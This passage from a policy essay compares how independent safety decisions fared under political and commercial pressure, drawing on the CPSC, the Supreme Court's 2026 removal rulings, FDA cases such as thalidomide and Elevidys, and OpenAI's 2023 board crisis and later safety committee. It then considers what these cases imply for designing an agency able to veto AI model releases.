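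The timing fits the staff dispute better than the battery vote, since the emails came hours after the refusal and eight days after the vote. Trump might have dismissed the three anyway. He removed dozens of officials from independent commissions that year, including two Democrats at the Federal Trade Commission in March. The case is poor evidence that anyone retaliated against a safety decision, but it shows that such a decision can be undone because the officials who made it lost their jobs over something else.

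### Forty days back, then a commission of one

The three commissioners sued, and on June 13, 2025, a federal judge in Maryland, Matthew Maddox, ordered their reinstatement. On July 23 the Supreme Court suspended his order in *Trump v. Boyle*, with three justices dissenting. It followed its May order in a case about the National Labor Relations Board. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the Court had reasoned in May that letting a dismissed official keep using executive power harms the government more than being kept out of office harms a wrongly dismissed official. That comparison leaves out the harm to the public, which may lose the official's vote on a safety rule.

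Dziak resigned in August. The commission normally needs three members to act, or two for up to six months. But before Dziak left, he and Feldman delegated nearly all its powers to the chairman and staff, and Feldman then ran it alone for about a year. Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* (2026) reports that enforcement largely continued, although the law generally did not let the commission delegate some powers, such as issuing subpoenas. No court had ruled on whether the delegation was lawful, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*.

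The commission also revived the battery standard, after a delay of almost fourteen months. Feldman sent a draft to the White House for review in August 2025, and the commission approved a proposal for public comment on June 22, 2026. Feldman (2026), *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on CPSC's Proposed Lithium-ion Battery*, cites deaths and devastating house fires and says that the review strengthened the proposal.

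Two Trump appointees, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, restored the quorum on September 8, 2026. Feldman's term ended in October, but the law lets him stay for up to another year. The administration has also proposed moving the commission's work into the health department, which would need an act of Congress, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC a Commission of One and Priorities for the Year Ahead* (2025). So the commission can still stop a manufacturer from selling a dangerous product, but its members can hardly refuse the president.

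### How Cook stayed in office

On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency, publicly accused Cook of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before she joined the central bank, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" On August 25 he announced that he had dismissed her for cause. No president before him had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111 years.

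A district judge ordered on September 9 that Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order, as it had in the commissioners' case. This time the justices left the order in force and scheduled a hearing for January. Cook therefore kept voting on interest rates, whereas the commissioners were out of office while the courts considered the law.

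The Court had signaled this difference in its May 2025 labor board order, which called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity." Justice Elena Kagan answered that the Fed's independence had the same legal basis as other agencies', as Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) recounts. Perhaps because the Court had drawn this distinction, Trump's lawyers argued that he had cause to fire Cook and never argued that her protection was unconstitutional.

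### The two rulings of June 29, 2026

Since 1935, for-cause protection had rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, one of the Court's rulings against Roosevelt. He had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, to replace him with someone friendlier to the New Deal. The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could forbid this, because the commission's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, and involved no executive power. Humphrey had died by then, and his heirs received back pay. Rexford Tugwell, one of Roosevelt's advisers, later thought this ruling might have been the main motive for the court-packing plan.

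In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another member of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without accusing either of any fault. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which Roberts counted as executive.

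He added that agencies free of the president tend to become dependent on Congress. Weingast and Moran's study of the same commission, described earlier, gives that claim some support.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling to build dozens of agencies. She also argued that the other safeguards fail if a president can dismiss commissioners without cause. Even if a law reserves seats for both parties, a president could dismiss everyone from the other party. Enough dismissals could leave a commission with a single member, as three dismissals and a resignation had already done to the safety commission.

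Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with Roberts but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies the power to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls that power too.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which the Supreme Court decided the same day by five votes to four, Roberts wrote that courts may review whether a president really has cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor. The misconduct must be substantial, and judges should consider how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Roberts read the law strictly partly because a president could otherwise use any mistake as a pretext, and governors who knew this would restrain themselves when they voted, which is a form of anticipatory restraint.

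But Cook won on a narrower ground. Trump had not shown her the evidence or given her a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a social media post was not enough. He may try again after taking those steps. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that presidents can still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully.

Roberts then upheld the protection itself, although the government had not challenged it. He relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which Congress had kept largely free of presidential control.

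| Justices | Protection for trade commissioners | Protection for Federal Reserve governors |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Kavanaugh | Struck down | Upheld |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | Would have kept | Upheld |
| Thomas | Struck down | Would have struck down |
| Alito, Gorsuch, Barrett | Struck down | Took no position |

Only two justices accept both the rule and the exception. Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the Court was settling hard questions far too early in the lawsuit. Clarence Thomas argued that the Federal Reserve, unlike the early banks, which regulated nobody, regulates much of the economy.

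Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the two decisions were in "serious tension". In *Slaughter* the Court had said that an agency always uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. The Federal Reserve does this too, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether other agencies might also qualify for the exception.

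Her objection is strong, and the historical evidence is weaker than Roberts suggests. Private stockholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. The president appointed the other five and could dismiss them. The president appoints every Federal Reserve governor, so the closest precedent supports letting the president dismiss them. Roberts replied that the details matter less than the principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy. But as Sotomayor pointed out, Congress had similar reasons for protecting other agencies.

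### What else protects the central bank

The Court mentioned several features besides history. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget and funds it mainly with interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress can't use the yearly budget to cut its funding, as it can with the safety commission. Privately owned regional banks also help set interest rates, and the president does not appoint their heads.

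The governors' terms last fourteen years and are staggered, so one of the seven seats should come open every two years. A president would then fill two seats in a four-year term and need eight years to appoint a majority. But governors often leave early. Cook first joined the board to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. Long terms also give little protection without a limit on dismissal because, as Roberts noted in *Cook*, the end date is then only the latest day an official can leave.

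Economists have mostly explained why a central bank should be independent. Jackson's opinion quotes a brief in which former Treasury secretaries and others argue that politicians gain from fast growth before an election, while the inflation it causes comes later. That is a good reason to want independence, but it doesn't explain why a president would accept it.

Some researchers look for that explanation in the bank's supporters. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that legal independence does little by itself, and that central banks keep inflation low where a strong financial industry wants low inflation and defends them. The political scientist Sarah Binder and the investor Mark Spindel argue in *The Myth of Independence* (2017) that Congress keeps the Federal Reserve partly so that it can blame the bank when the economy does badly, and that it rewrites the bank's powers after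 crises. Neither explanation depends much on the eighteenth-century banks.

An attack on the Federal Reserve can also cause market losses within hours. On April 21, 2025, US stocks and the dollar fell after Trump attacked its chairman, Jerome Powell. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing him. When he moved to fire Cook in August, markets barely reacted, and he went ahead. Market reactions may protect a chairman better than one governor among seven. But two episodes are weak evidence, and new tariffs were also unsettling markets that April.

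Fear of how markets would react may have influenced the judges as well. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the two who accepted both rulings, wrote that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the world economy.

The Second Bank had historical standing but not enough political support. President Andrew Jackson vetoed its new charter in 1832, won re-election easily and let the old one expire. The country then had no central bank for almost eighty years.

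Investors would probably oppose an AI regulator. Bondholders lose money if a president takes over the central bank and lets inflation rise, but shareholders in AI companies could gain if a president stopped a regulator from blocking a profitable model. The regulator would need support from others, such as insurers, companies that would have to pay for an accident, or voters who fear one.

### What Congress can still do

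Under these rulings, the president could almost certainly dismiss the heads of any federal AI commission that can forbid a developer to release a model, because such a commission enforces the law against private parties. Writing for-cause protection into its founding law would not help, because courts usually strike out such a clause and leave the rest of the law standing. The president would then control the safety veto.

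| Body | Can its heads have for-cause protection? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that licenses models, bans them or sues developers | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Body that only investigates and reports to Congress | Probably | No, though it can warn |
| Federal Reserve, with AI powers added | Doubtful | Yes |
| Specialized court like the Tax Court | Undecided | Only in a case someone brings |
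| Ordinary federal court | Judges already serve for life | Only in a case someone brings |

The Federal Reserve is an unpromising place for an AI veto. In a footnote to *Cook*, Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) reads this as a prohibition. The footnote only withholds approval, but a new law that relied on that distinction would be risky. A separate historical exception also seems unlikely, because no body in the 1790s did work much like testing AI models.

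Courts offer more independence but can't act until someone brings a case. Roberts also treated the decision to sue on the government's behalf as an executive power, so a president could protect a developer by telling the agency not to sue.

Congress can still control the agency's procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate confirmation of members, quorum requirements and supermajority votes, and warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. If an AI system needs the agency's approval before release, that delay can protect the public, because the system stays unreleased until the agency acts.

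Suppose a law creates five seats and requires four votes to approve an AI model's release, however many seats are empty. Two members object, and the president dismisses them. The three who remain still can't approve the model until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. If a majority of the sitting members were enough, those three could approve it the next day. The law would also have to forbid delegating the decision, or the members could hand it to their chairman, as Feldman and Dziak did. The same four-vote rule would help the developer if it applied to orders to withdraw a model already on sale, because the three remaining members couldn't issue one.

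This would not bind a determined president whose party controls the Senate, because the Senate could quickly confirm new members. A president might also tell officials not to enforce the ban.

The Court did not decide whether lower-ranking officials and career staff can keep their protection from being fired. Older rulings still support that protection, but Sotomayor warned that the reasoning in *Slaughter* could apply to these employees too. For an AI agency, protecting staff may matter as much as protecting its heads, because the staff would run the tests and record the results. A president could still overrule staff whose jobs were secure, but would find it harder to get them to report that a dangerous model was safe.

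## Health agencies: refusing approval, ordering a halt and giving advice

In the most famous refusal in US drug regulation, Frances Kelsey, a junior medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market from 1960 to 1962. In July 2025 the FDA asked a company to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy the agency had already approved, and partly backed down ten days later. Another health agency, which had no regulatory power, nearly lost its funding after it published advice on back pain in 1994.

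### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

Doctors often prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness. It was already on sale in about two dozen countries when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the US in September 1960, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Frances Oldham Kelsey had been at the FDA for a month. Her supervisors expected the application to be "a very easy one," she later wrote in an autobiography quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

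The default rule favored Merrell because a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after sending the FDA evidence that it was safe, unless the agency objected. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to reject it, and she had no data that did so. Merrell also lacked convincing data that it was safe.

Kelsey used the review procedure to get around this. If a reviewer told a company that its application was incomplete, the 60 days started again only when the company sent more material. She repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete, asking about nerve symptoms seen in Britain and the lack of data on pregnancy, as HowStuffWorks' *Frances Kelsey Stopped Thalidomide in Its Tracks, and Changed the FDA Forever* recounts. John Swann, an FDA historian, told The World (2013) that Merrell's evidence "looked more like testimonials".

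Merrell put what the FDA calls "constant pressure" on her and complained to her superiors, who backed her. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects, and Merrell gave up its application the following March. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

Kelsey refused to approve the drug without more evidence because the evidence she had was thin, not because she had predicted the birth defects. Similarly, Kenya's judges annulled an election because they couldn't verify the result, and they didn't say who had won.

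Under the old law, her method failed if she missed a single deadline for objecting. Eighteen months contain nine 60-day periods. An agency that misses one deadline in twenty (an invented figure) has a 37 percent chance of missing at least one of nine.

The veto also covered only sales. Merrell could still give thalidomide to American doctors for "trials" that involved little real research. Some pregnant women took it, and a few American children were born with the same defects. An AI law that blocks only public release would leave a similar gap, because a developer could still use the model internally or offer previews to selected customers.

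In October 1962 Congress changed the default so that a company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The company has to show with well-controlled studies that the drug is both safe and effective. Congress gave the FDA 180 days to decide, but the drug stays off the market if the agency is late. Congress also tightened the rules for trials.

Kelsey received a medal from President John F. Kennedy, which is unusual for someone who blocked a powerful company. She was also lucky that other countries were already using the drug, so the proof that she was right arrived within about a year. If every country had waited, the delay would have helped only if someone had run the missing tests. A reviewer who delays a good drug gets no such proof and may do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had sharply cut the number of new drugs and harmed patients more than it helped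 them.

### Elevidys: a request to stop

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Their muscles waste away, and most stop walking by their early teens. Elevidys, a treatment that costs $3.2 million, is a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein patients lack. Quartz reports that it fell short of expectations in a clinical trial, but families pressed the FDA to approve it anyway because they had so few options.

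In June 2024 the FDA fully approved Elevidys for patients aged four and over who could walk. For those who couldn't, it gave accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a treatment on early signs of benefit while it completes its studies. The consumer group Public Citizen found in the FDA's review documents that Peter Marks, the official in charge, had approved the wider use "by overriding the review team's recommendation".

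In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta Therapeutics. In June the company stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. Then a 51-year-old man died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to treat a different disease.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18 | The FDA asks Sarepta to stop all Elevidys shipments, and Sarepta refuses |
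| July 21 | Sarepta agrees to pause shipments from the next evening |
| July 28 | The FDA recommends resuming shipments for patients who can walk |
| July 29 | News breaks that Vinay Prasad, the official responsible for gene therapies, has left the FDA |
| August 9 | The health department announces Prasad's return |
| November 14 | The FDA announces a stronger warning and ends approval for patients who can't walk |

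Sarepta (2025) called the FDA's approach an "informal request" and said it had first learned of the request through the media. The company argued that the data showed no new danger to patients who could walk. The FDA could have tried to suspend the product's license, but might then have had to defend that decision at a hearing.

The FDA had other ways to put pressure on Sarepta. On the day of the request, it also halted trials of the company's therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease the 51-year-old man had, and revoked a designation for the company's virus technology. Three days later Sarepta agreed to the pause, saying that it needed a "productive and positive working relationship" with the agency. A company that wants approval for its next product has a reason to comply with even a request about its current one. An AI agency that approves each new model would have similar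 influence over models already released, if the developer expected the agency to last.

The pause hurt investors as well as families. Sarepta's shares fell to their lowest price in nearly ten years, according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*. They jumped when shipments could resume.

### The families' case

For most products, a regulator can treat a delay as the safe choice, but a boy with Duchenne loses muscle while he waits that a later approval can't restore. If he stops walking during the pause, he may no longer qualify for the treatment. So the FDA was choosing between two irreversible harms, and if the drug works, waiting was certain to harm some boys.

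The evidence for stopping was also weaker for boys who could walk. All three people who died could no longer walk, and one of them had received another product at a different dose. A pause limited to patients who couldn't walk would have matched the known deaths more closely, and Sarepta had already introduced one. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) describes how unsettling the news was for families with treatment scheduled that week.

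Finally, the patient bears the risk, and parents may reasonably accept a small chance of death to slow a disease that will otherwise kill their child. Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025) argued that the decision should stay with patients, families and their doctors. The company had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Nobody could be sure how much Elevidys helped, though, and families can't weigh a risk they don't know about. The treatment also leaves every patient with antibodies to the virus it uses, so patients can't expect a second dose and may be unable to receive a better therapy that uses the same virus. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy itself called reports of the deaths "profoundly upsetting". Patients and their families therefore had reason to want both access and a careful regulator.

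There was a strong case for continuing to treat boys who could walk, at least with better monitoring and clear warnings. That case depended on facts about this disease and these deaths, so much of it does not carry over to AI. People who use a dangerous AI model may put others at risk without their consent. Most users could also switch to another model, while families had no other approved gene therapy for Duchenne.

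### Pressure on the official

The FDA's reversal on July 28 had some scientific basis. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the agency had also been investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy and had by then found it unrelated to Elevidys. But the agency offered no conclusions about the three deaths behind its original request, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vinay Prasad departs FDA amid conservative criticism, controversy over Sarepta gene therapy*. The FDA did say that patients were "an important voice".

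Prasad had criticized Elevidys before he joined the FDA in May. During the pause, the activist Laura Loomer, who has unusual access to President Trump, attacked him for days as a "leftist saboteur". She mainly objected to his past political statements. Former senator Rick Santorum and a Wall Street Journal columnist attacked his record on patients' access to treatment. Analysts at two investment banks thought his departure could help companies that develop gene therapies.

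Politico reported that Trump ordered Prasad's removal over the objections of the health secretary and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary. It cited four people with knowledge of the decision, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vinay Prasad is back at the FDA after last month's surprise ouster*. Makary denied that the White House had forced Prasad out, but an anonymous source told Klein, Tirrell and colleagues, in *FDA official returns to agency after Loomer-led ouster*, that the White House had pressured Prasad to resign.

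Retaliation for the Elevidys decision was therefore probably part of the reason he left. Loomer's complaints would have put his job at risk even without it, and the FDA had already backed down before his departure became public. His return within two weeks limited the damage, but other officials had seen how quickly a senior regulator could lose his job.

The later label change suggests that the FDA still had power over the product. In November the FDA (2025) ended the approval for patients who can't walk, required its most prominent type of warning about liver failure, and ordered a study that follows 200 patients for at least a year each. Sarepta had stopped supplying the excluded group months earlier, so the change did not test whether the agency could win against a company that resisted.

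Prasad left again at the end of April 2026, and his deputy, Katherine Szarama, became acting director. Pressure on the agency had continued, and Senator Ron Johnson, who chairs an investigations subcommittee, was examining its refusals of drugs for rare diseases. He said of the FDA's career researchers that "their bias is 'no'" and that the commissioner should overrule them, according to Axios' *The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted* (2026). Marks had overruled reviewers on Elevidys in 2024, and Prasad overruled FDA scientists in the other direction when he narrowed their recommendations for Covid-19 vaccines. If one official can overrule the reviewers, opponents only have to influence or replace that official.

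Sarepta won back part of its market but still declined. By July 2026, when it named a new chief executive, sales of Elevidys were falling and the company had lost most of its market value in two years (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

In November 2026 the FDA refused another Duchenne treatment, Capricor's cell therapy deramiocel, for the second time since 2025. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency accused the company of "serious data integrity violations". The FDA did not need Capricor to cooperate, because the company can't sell deramiocel without approval. Families still lose a possible treatment, and Johnson's inquiry shows that refusing approval can provoke politicians too. But a refusal does not interrupt scheduled purchases or existing sales.

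### Advice on back pain

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which treatments work, and told it to sponsor guidelines for doctors. One of its research teams found that complications were common in spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and that no evidence supported using it to treat low-back pain. The North American Spine Society, a surgeons' association, formed a committee that attacked the findings, according to The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*.

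On December 8, 1994, the agency released a guideline for acute low-back pain that discouraged surgery and said that manipulation could help in the first month (Dynamic Chiropractic's *Federal Low Back Pain Guidelines Released*). Sofamor Danek, a maker of spinal implants, had gone to court to stop the guideline and lost. One surgeons' group, the American Association of Neurological Surgeons, announced its support for the guideline, MPA Media reports.

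The guideline could not stop surgeons from operating, but it threatened their incomes because insurers could cite it when refusing to pay. The surgeons lobbied the new Republican majority in the House, which already distrusted the agency and was looking for programs to cut. In 1995 the House voted to end the agency's funding.

The agency survived on a smaller budget. "We were cut in half," its spokeswoman told Managed Care (1999). In April 1996 it announced it would stop developing guidelines. Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 1999 and kept it focused on research. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to merge it into a new Office of Strategy.

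The surgeons may not have been solely responsible for the attack on the agency, since House Republicans might have attacked it anyway. Richard Deyo, a member of the guideline panel, blamed the furor largely on the spine society, but he was also defending his own work.

In the earlier model of retaliation, the surgeons had less to gain from attacking the agency than a company facing a ban would. But they also risked little, because few voters had heard of the agency. Some AI proposals would limit an agency to testing models and publishing warnings, partly to avoid a fight with developers. The back-pain case suggests that a warning can still provoke one if customers or insurers act on it. Even if courts let Congress protect the heads of such an agency from dismissal, Congress can still cut its budget.

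### Whose losses the public can see

| | Thalidomide | Elevidys | Back-pain guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if the agency does nothing | Sales begin after 60 days (since 1962, no sales) | Sales continue | Surgery continues |
| Who visibly loses from a no | Merrell | Boys awaiting treatment, their families, Sarepta and its investors | Surgeons and implant makers |
| Who speaks for the people protected | Kelsey, and later the public | Public Citizen, Doctors for America | Researchers and some medical groups |

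The default rule explains much, but not all, of the difference between Kelsey's success and the FDA's retreat over Elevidys. Kelsey also worked under a rule that favored sales. Her advantage over the later officials was that no American patient depended on thalidomide and other sedatives were available. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025) reports that more than 900 patients had received Elevidys when the FDA tried to stop it. Families waiting for the treatment could describe how a pause would harm them, but nobody could tell which boy's life the pause might save.

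Steinbrook supported the pause for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, and Doctors for America's *DFA Statement on Elevidys Removal and Subsequent Return to the Market* (2025) welcomed it, but neither had as much influence as parents speaking about their own children. Chiropractors supported the back-pain guideline and had an interest in the result, since they perform the manipulation it recommended, but they had less influence in Congress than the surgeons.

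An order to withdraw a released AI model, like the one the US government issued against two Anthropic models in June 2026, faces the same difficulty as the Elevidys request. Customers can say at once what they have lost, but people don't know whether an accident would have harmed them. If approval is required before release, no customers have the model to lose, although companies waiting for it will still complain. Early release on the promise of later tests, like accelerated approval for drugs, gives up much of this advantage. That can be justified for a fatal disease with no good treatment. For an AI model, the developer should have to show what people would lose by waiting for the tests.

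## OpenAI's board and safety committee, with two other company checks

The FDA could only ask Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, unless it was ready to defend a formal suspension. A company's board can order the managers to stop, because the managers work for the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

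Since October 2025, OpenAI has had a narrower check, a committee that can halt a model's release but does not run the company.

### What the directors controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary to raise money from investors, and capped their profits. The nonprofit's board had full control of the subsidiary. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI warned them that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

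The directors chose their own successors, so no investor or official could dismiss them or add seats. Formally, they were at least as secure as any court or agency described so far.

The board had nine members in early 2023, but three left that year and the remaining directors did not replace them. That left six: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority could dismiss the chief executive, so four votes were now enough. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The deposition was for a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission.

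### Five days in November

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 17 | Four directors dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigns. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive |
| November 18 | Executives and investors press the board to bring Altman back |
| November 19 | Talks fail, and the board names an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Around midnight Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman |
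| November 20 | More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter telling the board to resign |
| November 21 | The board agrees to reinstate Altman, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley give up their seats |

The employees wrote that they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

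Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Employees who quit usually risk their income, but OpenAI's staff could expect to do similar work for the same boss. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that week that his company had the people, computers and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

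The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value that spring. Altman's dismissal put this sale in doubt. Money may not explain all the signatures, since many employees admired Altman and the board had told them almost nothing. But because of the sale, employees gave up nothing by supporting Altman and might become rich.

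The departing directors won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and a law firm was to review what had happened. Altman was a director again by March 2024.

### The reasons the board gave and withheld

In its announcement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," but it gave no examples. The next day the chief operating officer told employees that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's safety practices.

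The directors had further evidence in a 52-page memo from Sutskever, which began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever said in the deposition that most of the supporting screenshots had come from Murati. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing format, because he feared Altman would find a way to suppress it.

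In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said the board had kept its plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had found out.

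That explains the secrecy before November 17 better than the silence afterward. The directors may have wanted to protect Murati and other sources, and their lawyers may have advised caution. But employees were deciding whom to trust that weekend and were hearing from only one side.

Publishing the memo might not have saved the board either. Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he had relied on unchecked secondhand accounts. The law firm, WilmerHale, found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the directors had rushed, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The board had no rule requiring it to hear him first, unlike the law that required President Trump to hear Lisa Cook, but a hearing would have produced a record to show the staff.

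According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board commissioned the review, but OpenAI never published it in full. Toner and McCauley reasonably argued that a board can't oversee safety if it can't believe the chief executive. Still, the directors were not refusing to release a particular model. The case shows what happened to a board that defied its management, but it is only indirect evidence of how a safety veto would have fared.

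### Why full legal authority was not enough

OpenAI's directors had about as much security as the law can give, but their opponents got around it by threatening to leave them without a company to govern.

If nearly everyone had left for Microsoft, the board would have kept a company with few employees and technology that Microsoft could also use. The research would have continued at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to put safety before profit. Directors who cared about safety therefore had a good reason to give in, and their opponents could sincerely make that argument.

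The employees' letter accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." That position is defensible for an organization that exists to prevent harm from AI, if destroying the company stops the dangerous work. In this case, most of the work would have moved to another employer. A law that binds every developer in a country would still apply after such a move, although developers might threaten to go abroad.

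The threat may have been partly a bluff. Some employees later told reporters that they had not wanted to work for Microsoft. Hiring 700 people and replacing their shares would have taken time, and the board could have waited to see who resigned. But waiting would have risked the whole company over a decision the board had not managed to explain.

Like the judges Epstein and Knight describe, the directors also misjudged how their opponents would react. WilmerHale found that the board had not expected to destabilize the company, and Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board had apparently prepared no public case and had won over few of the people whose work it needed.

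A dismissal is also a much larger step than a refusal to release a model. A delay of a few weeks costs some revenue but leaves the chief executive in office and the employees' shares intact, so people have less reason to revolt. This is one argument for a committee with narrower power.

### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company, which would have left the nonprofit as an ordinary charity for health care, education and science. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*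 (2025).

On October 28, 2025, both let OpenAI restructure in return for twenty concessions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. It also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has led since 2024.

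| Term of the agreements | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | OpenAI has not published the documents that define the committee's powers in detail |
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit | Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board |
| The chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and gets the same information | The nonprofit's board can apparently replace the chair for any reason |
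| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Outsiders can't see how the directors reach these decisions |

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's thresholds. This power is valuable because the committee does not first have to show that the model is dangerous. It can refuse a release because there is too little evidence that the model is safe, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

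It is less clear whether a model must wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee intervenes. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the restructuring, describes the committee as having an approval right over safety decisions, which suggests that the model must wait. But the published terms are also compatible with only a power to intervene. The group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that a non-public document from September 2024 apparently describes the committee's powers.

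The nonprofit gave up control of the whole business but kept control of safety decisions and the choice of directors. Shareholders can now dismiss the company's directors with a two-thirds vote, a power they lacked in 2023, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

That power is hard to use for now. The nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares after the restructuring. If it voted against a dismissal, a two-thirds majority would require 90 percent of the remaining shares. If new share sales reduced its stake to 20 percent, the requirement would fall to 83 percent. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement. A shareholder vote could not remove Kolter, because he is not on the company's board.

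The main gain since 2023 is that officials outside OpenAI can now enforce the arrangement. The old directors had no one to appeal to when staff and investors turned on them. The attorneys general can now sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements, and company executives must be available to meet them at least every quarter. As Not For Private Gain points out, the attorneys general could in principle also act against a committee that allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Few of the bodies in the earlier cases faced any penalty for failing to say no, and such a penalty would directly counter anticipatory restraint.

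This depends on OpenAI staying within reach of the two attorneys general. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists a commitment to remain in California among the concessions. It also depends on the attorneys general themselves, who are politicians and may not want to fight one of California's most valuable companies in court.

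### Two delays and no pushback

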